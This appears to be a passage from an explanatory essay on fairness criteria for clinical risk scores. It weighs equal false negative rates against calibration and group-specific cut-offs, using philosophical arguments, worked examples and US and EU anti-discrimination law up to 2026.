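| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
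| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 2 of 20, or 10% | 4 of 10, or 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as an A student in Section 1. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about his section, because with the same rubric his paper would have got a B in Section 1 too.

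Long strengthens the point by making the teacher slightly harsher on Section 1. Suppose the teacher gives 12 Bs there and is right about only nine. Section 1 still has the lower error rate among A papers, at 15% against 40% in Section 2, but now Filbert should be glad to be in Section 2. Long concludes that a higher error rate gives nobody a reason to wish they had belonged to the other group. Without such a reason, nobody has a complaint of unfairness based on the rates, so the gap in rates isn't enough to make the procedure unfair.

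The example doesn't transfer directly to false negatives, because the share of B papers that wrongly get an A is 20% in both sections. The two-group clinic is a better example. A sick person at 5% risk in group A might complain that the clinic misses 20% of the sick in group A and only 11.1% in group B. But the clinic doesn't test people at 5% risk in group B either, so this person would be no better off there. If the clinic lowered group A's cut-off to equalise the rates, people at 5% risk in group A would have a 44% chance of a test. A sick person at 5% risk in group B would then have a good reason to wish they were in group A.

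The argument is weaker when the score uses group membership. Aggarwal and colleagues put the risk of diabetes for a 35-year-old with a BMI of 25 at 1.4% if the person is White and 3.8% if the person is Asian. With a cut-off of 1.5%, only the Asian patient is tested. A White patient who has diabetes could truthfully say that doctors would have found it in an Asian person of the same age and BMI.

Long could answer that this objection relies on hindsight, and that the clinic treated everyone with a 1.4% risk alike. That is a good answer if risk is what gives patients a claim to care, but someone who thinks the claim comes from illness has no reason to accept it. For scores that use race, Long's argument and the argument for equal false negative rates therefore depend on opposite views about whether the claim comes from risk or illness.

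Long also argues that if unequal false negative rates were unfair, there would always be some reason to raise the cut-off for the group with the lower rate, even if other reasons outweighed it. In diabetes screening, fairness would give doctors a reason to refuse tests to Asian patients, who have higher rates of diabetes. Long thinks no such reason exists in cases like this. A defender of equal rates can reply that the reason exists but is weak, and intuition may not be precise enough to tell a weak reason from none.

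Long also asks why one error rate should take priority, given that equalising both is usually impossible. In medicine, the reason to prioritise the false negative rate is that a sick patient generally has more to gain from a test than a healthy one has to lose. But the break-even risk already accounts for this difference.

Long thinks error rates can still matter indirectly. If a large share of a community's harmless members are in jail, each further mistake may do more damage. Missed illness might have a similar effect if people stopped trusting a clinic that had told their neighbours they were well. But neighbours would notice the number of missed cases, which need not follow the false negative rate. The two-group clinic, for example, misses 25 people per 1,000 in both groups, even though their false negative rates differ.

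### Forty coins in two rooms

Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), tried to settle whether fairness requires equal false negative rates by using an example in which nobody could suspect unfairness. Forty people each receive a random coin and are randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Each coin is biased and labeled with its true chance of landing heads. Someone has to predict how each coin will land, and the best method is to predict heads if the label is above 50%. Hedden assumes for simplicity that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

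| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10, or 10% | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10, or 30% | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Heads predictions that are right | 9 of 12, or 75% | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| Tails predictions that are right | 7 of 8, or 87.5% | 6 of 10, or 60% |
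| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Average label, coins that land heads | 68.75% | 52% |
| Average label, coins that land tails | 31.25% | 48% |

Of the 11 statistical criteria of fairness that Hedden considers from the literature, this method satisfies only calibration within groups. It violates the others because of infra-marginality. Most of the coins in room A are strongly biased toward heads or tails, while every coin in room B has close to a 50% chance of landing heads. The well-known impossibility results can't explain the violations, because half the coins in each room land heads.

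Hedden concludes that equal false negative rates are not necessary for fairness. If a method is perfectly fair, a gap in the rates is not even a small unfairness outweighed by something else. This conclusion applies to predictions, and Hedden is more open-minded about decisions. When a fair prediction has bad effects on a disadvantaged group, Hedden suggests responding without changing the prediction, for example through taxes or reparations, and lists group-specific cut-offs among the possible responses. A hospital could therefore agree with Hedden and still use group-specific cut-offs if it had a reason other than the error rates.

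### Replies to the coin case

Hedden admits that rooms are unlike races and sexes. Nobody has been oppressed for being in room A, and the room doesn't affect a person's coin. With thousands of people in each room, random assignment would almost never produce such different collections of coins. When social groups differ in their risks, the difference usually has a cause, which may be an injustice. Still, one fair case with unequal rates refutes the claim that fairness always requires equal rates.

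A reply summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that the coin case doesn't apply to most automated decision systems in use today. As Fleisher explains the objection in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, a coin's label gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, whereas a trained system estimates one person's risk from what happened to other people. Fleisher responds by changing the case so that the coins come from a factory in batches, all the coins in a batch have the same bias, and the labels are estimates from earlier coins in the batch. The predictions now depend on other coins but seem just as fair.

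This works because the coins in a batch are alike, whereas patients of the same age and weight can differ in other ways. Whoever designs a score decides which facts define a "batch" of patients. A designer who chose facts that were informative about men's hearts but not women's would put many women with very different risks into one batch. The objection therefore does not justify requiring equal rates, but it is right that Hedden's labels leave out the choice of what to measure.

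Some philosophers defend equalised odds by revising it. On one version, the criterion concerns only what is already true of a person at the time of the decision. Before a toss, it is true that a coin leans towards heads, but not yet true that it will land heads. The method in Hedden's story classifies every coin's leaning correctly, so its error rates are equal, at zero, in both rooms. A disease, unlike the result of a toss, is already present or absent when the decision is made. Under the revised criterion, everybody who has the disease should face the same objective chance of being missed, even if nobody can check whether the chances are equal.

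A small change to Hedden's story casts doubt on this defence. Suppose all 40 people have already tossed their coins and covered them with cups. Ten people in each room now definitely have heads. The labels are still the best available evidence, and using them gives the same predictions and the same false negative rates of 10% and 40%. Covering the coins does not seem to make the method unfair.

The people in room B could still complain that their labels are less informative. If somebody could have made better labels and did so only for room A, they have a serious grievance against that person, but if nobody could have, they are merely unlucky. Defenders of the revised criterion similarly worry that the circumstances of poor or marginalised people can produce misleading evidence about them. In medicine, a patient who rarely sees a doctor has few warning signs on record and may look healthier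 than they are. Such misleading evidence can cause a high false negative rate, and the remedy is to collect better evidence.

### Calibration and error ratios

The coin case doesn't rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, but it doesn't establish it as one either. Fleisher imagines a city that gives every house the top score for lead paint, because missing a house could poison children and removing the paint is cheap. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so the top score means a higher risk for them than for white homeowners. The scores are therefore not calibrated, yet nobody has grounds to complain. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen observes that people don't regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and finds it difficult to see why algorithms should be different. Clinics still need calibration in practice because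 a common cut-off on risk depends on it.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman raises a related objection in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that a score that means the same thing for every group helps people decide what to *believe* about a patient, while fairness usually concerns how people *act*. She proposes looking at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, because a decision-maker who accepts many false positives to avoid one false negative in one group, but few in another, may care more about one group's errors. Hellman thinks an unequal ratio gives people "important reasons to suspect" unfairness but isn't unfair in itself. Improving the algorithm's accuracy reduces the problem.

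A ratio of errors is an unreliable guide to how a clinic values them. One can count the errors themselves, or follow Hedden's version of the criterion and compare the two error rates. In the two-group clinic, these give opposite results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Needless tests per missed case | 400 to 25, or 16 | 300 to 25, or 12 |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 45.7% / 20%, or 2.3 | 38.7% / 11.1%, or 3.5 |

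The clinic uses one cut-off and values errors identically in both groups. Yet it would seem more concerned about missing cases in group A if judged by the number of missed cases, and in group B if judged by the false negative rates. Hellman's suspicion makes more sense for a judge or police officer whose standard is hidden than for a clinic with a written cut-off.

### The final decision in medicine

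Grote and Keeling defend unequal error rates in algorithms when the inequality favours patients who have had worse care. Their example is an algorithm that Pierson and colleagues trained to predict patients' reported knee pain from X-rays. Doctors usually grade knee osteoarthritis on a scale developed decades ago in a white British population. At the same grade, Black patients report more pain than white patients, and a low grade can keep them from surgery. The algorithm, trained on a more diverse sample that was about 20% Black, accounted for much more of the racial difference in pain than the standard grades did.

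Grote and Keeling suppose that this algorithm is more accurate for Black patients than for white ones. It would then fail the usual fairness criteria. They think hospitals may use it anyway if the final diagnoses and treatments are fair, since only those affect patients. A doctor can correct an algorithm's errors or add new ones. In a criminal justice experiment by Green and Chen, people who saw an algorithm's risk assessments tended to adjust the risk upwards for Black defendants and downwards for white ones.

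Suppose the score in the two-group clinic misses 25 sick people in each group, as before, but doctors then notice symptoms in 15 of them in group A and five in group B. The final false negative rates are 10 of 125, or 8%, and 20 of 225, or 8.9%. A hospital that had changed its cut-offs to equalise the score's rates would have been correcting a gap that its doctors had already mostly closed. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further, calling the link between an algorithm's statistical properties and people's real outcomes "at best a nebulous relationship".

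The dispute continues when the focus shifts to final decisions. Grote and Keeling say that statistical criteria remain meaningful for measuring the fairness of these decisions. But final false negative rates are also averages, and they can differ between groups even if every doctor and every algorithm applies one standard to all patients. Grote and Keeling avoid this difficulty by limiting a patient's complaint to gaps that arise from bias. On their account, a gap in final false negative rates is unfair only if somebody can trace it to bias in the algorithm or the doctor.

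### A requirement, a rule of thumb or an alarm

If a hospital finds false negative rates of 20% in one group and 11.1% in another, people who call for equal rates can mean different things.

| Equal rates as | What the hospital does | What would justify leaving the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement | Changes the cut-offs until the rates match | Nothing |
| A rule of thumb | Narrows the gap unless it has evidence that this would do more harm than good | An estimate of the harm to patients |
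| An alarm | Looks for the cause before it changes anything | A harmless cause, such as a different spread of risk |

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues relate the use of fairness criteria such as equal false negative rates to two traditions in ethics. On a duty-based view, people should respect a fairness criterion as an end in itself, whatever the results. On an outcome-based view, the criterion is a means to good results, so people should drop it when it produces bad ones. They consider both views defensible in principle, but say that equal error rates are hard to justify by outcomes in their diabetes example.

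Anyone who defends equal false negative rates as a duty must specify that duty. The claims argument is one attempt, and it fails mainly because equal group rates don't give individual sick people equal chances. Other duties tend to count against group-specific cut-offs. For example, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues mention that advocates of race-blind scores might think it inherently wrong to base a decision about someone on their group.

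Equal false negative rates would be a useful rule of thumb for a hospital that could measure error rates but could not estimate benefit and harm. Few hospitals are in that position, because the records they need to set group-specific cut-offs would also let them check calibration and correct a faulty score directly. The rule might still help an outside auditor who sees only the counts of missed and detected cases.

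There is a stronger case for treating unequal false negative rates as a warning sign of unfairness. Fleisher argues that meeting or violating a fairness criterion is only evidence about whether a system is fair, and that the strength of this evidence depends on what people know about the task. Even Hedden accepts that a violation may be some evidence of unfairness. Fleisher's account also explains why neither equal nor unequal rates can settle whether a system is fair. For example, a clinic that used a careful score in one group and tested people at random in another could have equal false negative rates while treating the second group badly.

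How much a gap reveals depends on how often fair systems have one too. Suppose 30% of scores are biased against some group, and 80% of the biased ones have a noticeable gap in false negative rates. If 60% of unbiased scores also have a gap, because the groups' risks are spread differently, the probability that a score with a gap is biased is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 36%

The gap raises the probability that the score is biased only from 30% to 36%. If just 5% of unbiased scores had a gap, the probability would be 87%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same statistic can be strong evidence in a field where unbiased scores rarely have a gap and weak evidence in a field where they often do.

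### Tasks that should be equally hard

In speech recognition, a gap in error rates between groups is strong evidence of unfairness. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite a study in which leading systems made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers, probably because developers had trained them on too few recordings of Black speakers. Nobody would expect one group's words to be much harder to transcribe than another's, so a fair system should have similar error rates across groups. The same reasoning applies to programs that classify gender from photographs, which in another study did worst with dark-skinned women.

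People's actual risk of diabetes differs by age, weight and ancestry. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues therefore expect error rates to be of limited use for identifying faults in risk scores.

Many medical tasks fall somewhere between the two. Finding a broken bone on an X-ray resembles transcription because the break is either visible or not. A large gap in error rates between races would therefore be suspicious, though we couldn't tell its cause from the gap alone. More training data would be the natural remedy for a speech recogniser, but in Lotfinia and colleagues' study of chest X-rays, training on racially balanced images did not remove the gaps in false positive rates.

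Deciding that a task is harder for one group for harmless reasons also takes some care. A disease may be harder to detect in women because its symptoms are less distinctive in women, or because researchers studied mostly men and never looked for the signs that would identify it in women. In either case, a score could be calibrated for both sexes and still have a higher false negative rate for women. If the signs exist and nobody has looked for them, women have a legitimate complaint, and a lower cut-off would do little to address it.

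## Other grounds for different cut-offs, and the law

A hospital can reject equal false negative rates as a goal and still need different cut-offs for different groups. A given measurement may indicate more risk in one group than in another, one group may benefit more from treatment, or a faulty score may understate one group's risk. In these cases, using different cut-offs applies the same standard to everybody. When care is scarce, or when treating one patient affects others, a hospital may also choose to favour a group that is worse off.

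### One measurement, two risks

Many guidelines set cut-offs on a measurement, such as weight or a blood count, rather than on risk. A single cut-off works only if a given measurement implies the same risk for everyone. Suppose each unit of a blood marker corresponds to one percentage point of risk in one group and two points in another. With a break-even risk of 10%, the right cut-offs are 10 units and 5 units. With a single cut-off of 10 units, people in the second group would not qualify until their risk reached 20%.

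BMI is an example of a measure for which cut-offs might differ by group, because Asian adults have a higher risk of diabetes than White adults of the same age and BMI.

If the measurement means the same thing in both groups, a separate cut-off does harm. Until 2024, hospitals in the Philadelphia area used race-based guidelines for anaemia in pregnancy. According to *Philadelphia hospitals drop race-based algorithms* (Axios, 2024), officials expected that dropping these and other race adjustments would speed up diagnosis for pregnant Black patients, among others.

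To choose between one cut-off and two, a hospital has to compare the groups' risks at each reading, not their false negative rates.

### Different gains and burdens

If the burden of a test is 1 unit and the gain from finding a case is 9, the break-even risk is 10%. If the treatment works half as well in one group, finding a case is worth 4.5 units, and the group's break-even risk rises to 1/5.5, or 18.2%. It rises by the same amount if the burden of the test doubles instead, for example because a scan is more dangerous for that group.

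The best cut-offs can then differ in the opposite direction from those that equalise false negative rates. In the section on methods, risks are spread evenly from 0 to 60% in group C and from 0 to 20% in group D, so equal rates require D's cut-off to be a third of C's. But if the treatment works half as well in D, the best cut-off is 18.2% for D and still 10% for C, even though the clinic would miss 83% of D's cases.

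The groups need not be demographic. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a policymaker who sets a higher risk cut-off for detaining single parents before trial than for detaining people without children, because jailing a parent does more harm to society.

### Repairing a score

A hospital can also use different cut-offs to compensate for a miscalibrated score. Suppose the score is half the actual risk for everyone in group C but is accurate for group D. A score cut-off of 10% then corresponds to an actual risk of 20% in group C. The table compares three policies, with losses in the same units as before.

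| | Score left as it is | Score repaired | Equal false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual risk at the cut-off, group C | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Actual risk at the cut-off, group D | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| False negative rate, group C | 11.1% | 2.8% | 6.25% |
| False negative rate, group D | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Loss in group C | 83 | 0 | 21 |
| Loss in group D | 0 | 0 | 62 |

The faulty score harms group C, even though group C has the lower false negative rate, so someone who looked only at the rates would try to help group D. Repairing the score removes the whole loss but widens the gap in false negative rates from 14 to 22 percentage points, much as recalibrating the statin calculator did. Equalising the rates leaves the total loss at 83 units and moves most of it to group D, even though that group's score was not faulty.

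The hospital could make the repair without rebuilding the score, by keeping the old scores and using a cut-off of 5% for group C. This is the same policy as correcting the scores and using 10% for everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend looking for such faults by regressing patients' outcomes on their estimated risk and their group. If the coefficient on the group is close to zero, a given score corresponds to roughly the same actual risk in each group.

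A calibration check can miss some faults. Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained a diabetes model on data in which Asian patients' ages and BMIs contained random errors. The errors pushed estimates towards the group's average, so 97% of Asian patients were above the 1.5% cut-off, compared with 81% when the model used accurate measurements. The scores were still calibrated, but they would have led to more unnecessary tests. A new cut-off can't restore the lost information, so a hospital would need better measurements.

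### Predicting cost instead of need

A calibration check can also miss label bias, because it uses the same faulty records as the score. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues described an algorithm that referred patients to a programme for people with complex medical needs. The algorithm predicted the cost of their care, which is a poor measure of how ill someone is.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied the problem with a synthetic dataset that closely mirrors the original records of about 43,000 White and 5,600 Black patients. They trained a model, without using race, to predict who would be in the top tenth for spending. Its predictions of cost were calibrated for both races. But among patients with similar predicted costs, Black patients were considerably more likely to have five or more active chronic conditions. Black patients probably had worse access to care, so less was spent on them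 than on equally ill White patients.

Suppose the programme has about 1,000 places. Equalising false negative rates, with high cost as the outcome, has this effect:

| | Highest predicted cost first | Equal false negative rates |
|---|---|---|
| High-cost patients enrolled | 758 | 747 |
| Black patients enrolled | 205 | 113 |

Black patients were more likely to have high costs, so the model missed a smaller share of their high-cost cases. Equalizing false negative rates therefore raised their cut-off and took 92 places from them, although the score already understated their needs. Among women aged 25 to 34, Black patients had lower costs and higher error rates, and equalizing the rates gave them more places.

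Obermeyer and colleagues suggested predicting health instead of cost. The same remedy applies to diabetes scores trained on doctors' diagnoses, which understate risk most for minority patients. Corbett-Davies and colleagues would go further and choose the patients the programme would help most. They estimated the benefit for each patient and found that it had almost no relation to the number of chronic conditions (a correlation of 0.05). A hospital with good estimates of benefit would have less need to adjust cut-offs by group, because the estimates would already reflect who benefits.

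### Shared and competing interests

Paulus and Kent, in *Predictably unequal* (2020), distinguish "non-polar" predictions, where the interests of the people involved broadly align, from "polar" ones, where they compete. Diabetes screening is non-polar because a health service can test everyone who would benefit. The care programme is polar because giving a place to one patient means refusing another.

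Kidney transplants are polar too. The Philadelphia hospitals also removed race from their test of kidney function. Axios reports that this moved more than 720 patients up the transplant lists, and that 63 of them had received a kidney by October 2024. Since donated kidneys are scarce, other patients must have moved down. If the old test overstated Black patients' kidney function, the change corrected an injustice, but the patients who moved down were still worse off.

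When groups' interests compete, a hospital has to decide how much each group's benefit should count. Suppose the two-group clinic has only 500 tests, and a test is worth 1 unit to a person at 20% risk in group A and 3 units to a person at 40% risk in group B. The clinic would give all 500 tests to group B if it counted everyone's benefit equally, but to group A if it thought past neglect made a benefit to that group more than three times as important as an equal benefit to group B.

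Effects on other people can also justify different cut-offs, without special concern for any group. Suppose an infection spreads faster in group A, so finding a case there benefits others half as much as it benefits the patient. The total gain rises from 9 units to 13.5, and the break-even risk falls from 10% to 6.9%. Corbett-Davies and Goel give examples from outside medicine, such as a lender that sets different standards for different groups to improve the long-term distribution of wealth.

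### Proposition 15

People who disagree about how to weigh two groups may still agree that some policies are wasteful. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make this precise with a set of possible views about the value of an offer to each person. The views may differ about the groups' importance, but they must agree on two things:

1. whether an offer to a given person does more good than harm;
2. which members of the same group would benefit more.

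A policy is Pareto efficient if no other affordable policy is better on at least one of these views and at least as good on all the rest. By Proposition 15, every Pareto efficient policy has a cut-off for each group. Let u(x) be the value of an offer to person x on any one of the views, and let t be the cut-off for that person's group, which can't be negative. The policy makes an offer when u(x) > t and none when u(x) < t.

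If a clinic tests one member of a group and refuses another who would benefit more, it can swap them at no extra cost. It can also stop making offers that do more harm than good. Everybody will prefer both changes. Once the clinic has made all such improvements, the views differ only on how to choose between groups.

The proposition allows the groups' cut-offs to differ but doesn't require it. A common cut-off is one of the efficient policies if counting everyone's benefit equally is one of the acceptable views. The proposition also doesn't establish which group deserves priority.

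### When parity isn't wasteful

Rules that equalise one rate can be efficient when tests are scarce. A clinic with two groups chooses two cut-offs, so it can often meet two conditions, a fixed number of tests and an equal rate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make this point about equal false positive rates, demographic parity and a causal version of predictive parity, and the same argument applies to equal false negative rates. Equalised odds adds a third condition, and they prove that, for almost every distribution of risks, a policy that meets it is worse than some alternative on every acceptable view.

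In the two-group clinic, equalizing false negative rates can be efficient or inefficient, depending on the number of tests. With 500 tests, it means testing about 263 people at 20% risk in group A and 237 people at 40% risk in group B. This is efficient because everyone tested stands to benefit and, within each group, nobody is tested ahead of someone at higher risk. With 1,000 tests, about 41 go to people at 5% risk, who are better off without them, while people at 40% risk go untested. On any acceptable view, the clinic should give those tests to the people at 40% risk instead.

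Even an efficient parity policy needs further justification, because a clinic with 500 tests could divide them between the two groups in any proportion and still be efficient. Requiring equal false negative rates produces the split of 263 and 237, but it doesn't justify giving group A 263 tests rather than 150 or 400. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say it is unclear why anyone should prefer the policy that happens to equalise an error rate, and they would rather compare the efficient policies directly.

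Chohlas-Wood and colleagues attempted such a comparison by surveying 144 Americans about free rides to court. The sample matched the country by sex, age and ethnicity. In the survey, 19% chose the allocation that got the most people to court. On average, respondents gave 55% of the rides to Black residents, who made up half the population, but opinions varied widely. The researchers treat such a poll as only one input into a decision, partly because it is hard to say whose views should count. For a cancer scan, people on the waiting list may have a better claim to be asked than a national sample.

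### Subgroup net benefit

*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* proposes a different measure of fairness. Ordinary net benefit gives a score of zero to a policy of treating nobody, in every group, even though the policy is worse for a group with more disease. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* therefore adds the group's health to the formula:

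subgroup net benefit = 1 − base rate + λ × (net benefit per patient)

Here λ is the share of the disease's harm that treatment prevents, from 0 for a useless treatment to 1 for a complete cure. A group scores 1 if nobody is ill and 0 if everybody is ill and untreated. Both λ and the break-even risk can differ between groups.

The paper tests the measure on 477,558 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The model predicts who will develop type 2 diabetes within five years, and people with a risk of at least 15% are referred to a diet and exercise programme that prevents 58% of cases. The scores per 10,000 people are:

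| | Nobody referred | Model that uses ethnicity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |

The Asian group starts with the most disease and gains the most, so the gap between it and the White group shrinks from 421 to 373. A model without ethnicity gave the Asian group 32 fewer points.

When there is no shortage, this standard avoids the main drawback of equal false negative rates, because nobody has to lose a worthwhile test. A population's score is the average of its groups' scores, weighted by size, so a clinic can get the highest overall score by giving each group its best cut-off. Doing so also raises the lowest group's score as far as any cut-off can.

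A hospital that tried to *equalise* the scores would face the levelling-down problem again. One policy in the paper, which refers a random 5% of people to the programme, narrowed the gap between the Asian and White groups by 25 points, but only by making both groups worse off. The two-group clinic has the same problem. If treatment prevents half the harm (λ = 0.5), group A scores 903 per 1,000 and group B scores 858. Even ending all testing in group A would not close the gap, because group A would still score 875. The paper avoids this problem by recommending that developers raise the lowest score.

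The result also depends on λ, which is often uncertain. If treatment is a complete cure, group A scores 931 and group B 942, so group A becomes the worse-off group. The order reverses at λ = 0.9. A hospital that wants to prioritize the worse-off group therefore needs to know how well the treatment works to identify that group.

### Lung scans with a limit

When scans are scarce, maximizing the total benefit again conflicts with helping the worst-off group. The paper's other example concerns CT scans for lung cancer, offered to people with a six-year risk of at least 1.5%. The paper assumes that screening reduces deaths from lung cancer by 20%. Without a limit on scans, about 4.8% of the 480,488 participants would qualify. If the population is divided into fifths by deprivation, all five groups would benefit, and the most deprived would gain most, at 5 points per 10,000.

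If the health service can scan only 3% of people, it has to raise the cut-off for someone. The most deprived fifth scores 4.2 points higher under the efficient policy that favours it most than under the one that favours it least, but the overall score is 0.8 points lower. The paper calls the overall differences very small, and per person they are, but so is the benefit of screening. Even unlimited screening raises the overall score by less than 2.7 points, so a loss of 0.8 is at least 30% of the most the programme could achieve.

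If the five groups are equal in size, the rest of the population loses about 2 points per 10,000, and its total loss is nearly twice the total gain of the most deprived fifth. Some people will think this loss is justified because the policy helps the group with the most lung cancer. Unlike parity in diabetes screening, the policy gives scans only to people whose risk is above the break-even risk.

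### Removing race from clinical tools

Many American hospitals are moving away from using race at all. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have given up race-based tools. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) reports that the Philadelphia coalition changed four: the kidney function test, a lung function test, a calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean, and the anaemia guidelines. CHCF's *Eliminating Harmful Race-Based Clinical Algorithms*, a report on a May 2026 meeting, urges California to act and cites a New York coalition as evidence that hospitals can change quickly.

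Critics object that tools without race may be less precise. The Digital Medicine Society's *De-Implementing Racial Bias in Healthcare* argues in reply that individual care should rely on the most relevant evidence about a patient, not on broad racial categories. This is convincing when better evidence exists, but in diabetes screening, a model with many more facts about each patient was still miscalibrated by race. Removing race improves a tool if the old adjustment made the same reading mean different risks in different groups, but makes it worse if the adjustment made those risks equal. Hospitals have to check this separately for each tool.

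Cut-offs that differ by race would be hard to apply to patients who don't fit the racial categories, a problem the coalition wanted to end. Axios reports that multiracial patients, and others outside a tool's categories, were sometimes excluded or got unclear guidance. The diabetes cut-offs that equalise false negative rates are 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients, so a doctor would have no obvious rule for a patient with a 1.8% risk who has one White and one Asian parent.

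### American law in late 2026

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a trait such as race. Disparate impact means harming a group with a rule that doesn't mention the trait. An unequal false negative rate at a common cut-off could at most be a disparate impact, whereas cut-offs that differ by race are disparate treatment on their face.

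The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause restricts public bodies, including public hospitals, and other laws restrict private ones. Corbett-Davies and colleagues explain that government may use race in a limited way to further a compelling interest, but that courts rarely accept this justification. University admissions were the main exception until the Supreme Court ended it in 2023, in *SFFA v. Harvard*. How far the ruling extends to medicine is unsettled.

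A hospital with race-specific cut-offs would have to explain why it refuses a test to one patient but offers it to a lower-risk patient of another race. That would be hard to defend as necessary, especially if neither patient is better off. A score that uses race as a predictor could also face a legal challenge, but the hospital could answer that the score makes care more accurate for every group. Giving priority to deprived areas is legally safer because it doesn't classify patients by race, though courts can object to an obvious stand-in for race.

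Disparate impact law never required equal error rates. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court rejected an employer's high-school diploma requirement because it kept Black workers from promotion and had little to do with the job. The requirement would have been lawful if the work had made a diploma necessary. A clinic could similarly defend a common cut-off by showing that it matches the break-even risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention an Idaho bill that would have required equal error rates for tools used before trial, but legislators never passed it.

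Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Under it, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2024) issued the federal rule that deals most directly with clinical scores. The rule forbids hospitals and insurers from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". They must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age or similar traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The rule took effect in stages from July 2024 (McDermott, *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*). It doesn't require hospitals to equalise false negative rates, but they would have to examine any tool with race-specific cut-offs.

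The federal government has since turned against disparate-impact rules. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the government to stop enforcing them, HR Dive reports. That December, the Department of Justice (2025) removed them from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. On 23 July 2026, HHS (2026) announced the same change for health care.

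The HHS rule took effect the next day, without a public comment period, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. Private individuals already couldn't sue under the old provisions after the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval*, so enforcement had depended on the government. A patient who objects only to a clinic's unequal false negative rates by race therefore has little chance of a remedy under Title VI.

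Section 1557 may still allow claims based on disparate impact, but the courts haven't settled this. CHLPI (2025) describes a case in which people with HIV argued that an insurance plan harmed them disproportionately by making them use mail-order pharmacies. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether Section 1557 allows such claims. The July 2026 rule amended the Title VI regulations, not the 2024 rule on decision tools, but it is uncertain how strictly HHS will enforce the 2024 rule. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, describes federal requirements as narrowing and advises hospitals to set their own standards, including criteria for when to keep race or ancestry in a model. State law can go further than federal law; Illinois and California, for example, have broader rules on disparate impact.

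### Europe

European Union law has kept the principle of disparate impact, which American agencies are abandoning. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers health care and prohibits disparate impact, which it calls indirect discrimination, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A common cut-off at the break-even risk would have a good defence under that test. The directive also prohibits treating people less favourably because of their race, with a limited exception for measures that compensate for disadvantage, so a higher cut-off for an ethnic minority would be difficult to justify in Europe too. The EU's AI Act, which is taking effect in stages, requires developers of high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to examine their data for bias, but it doesn't require equal false negative rates.
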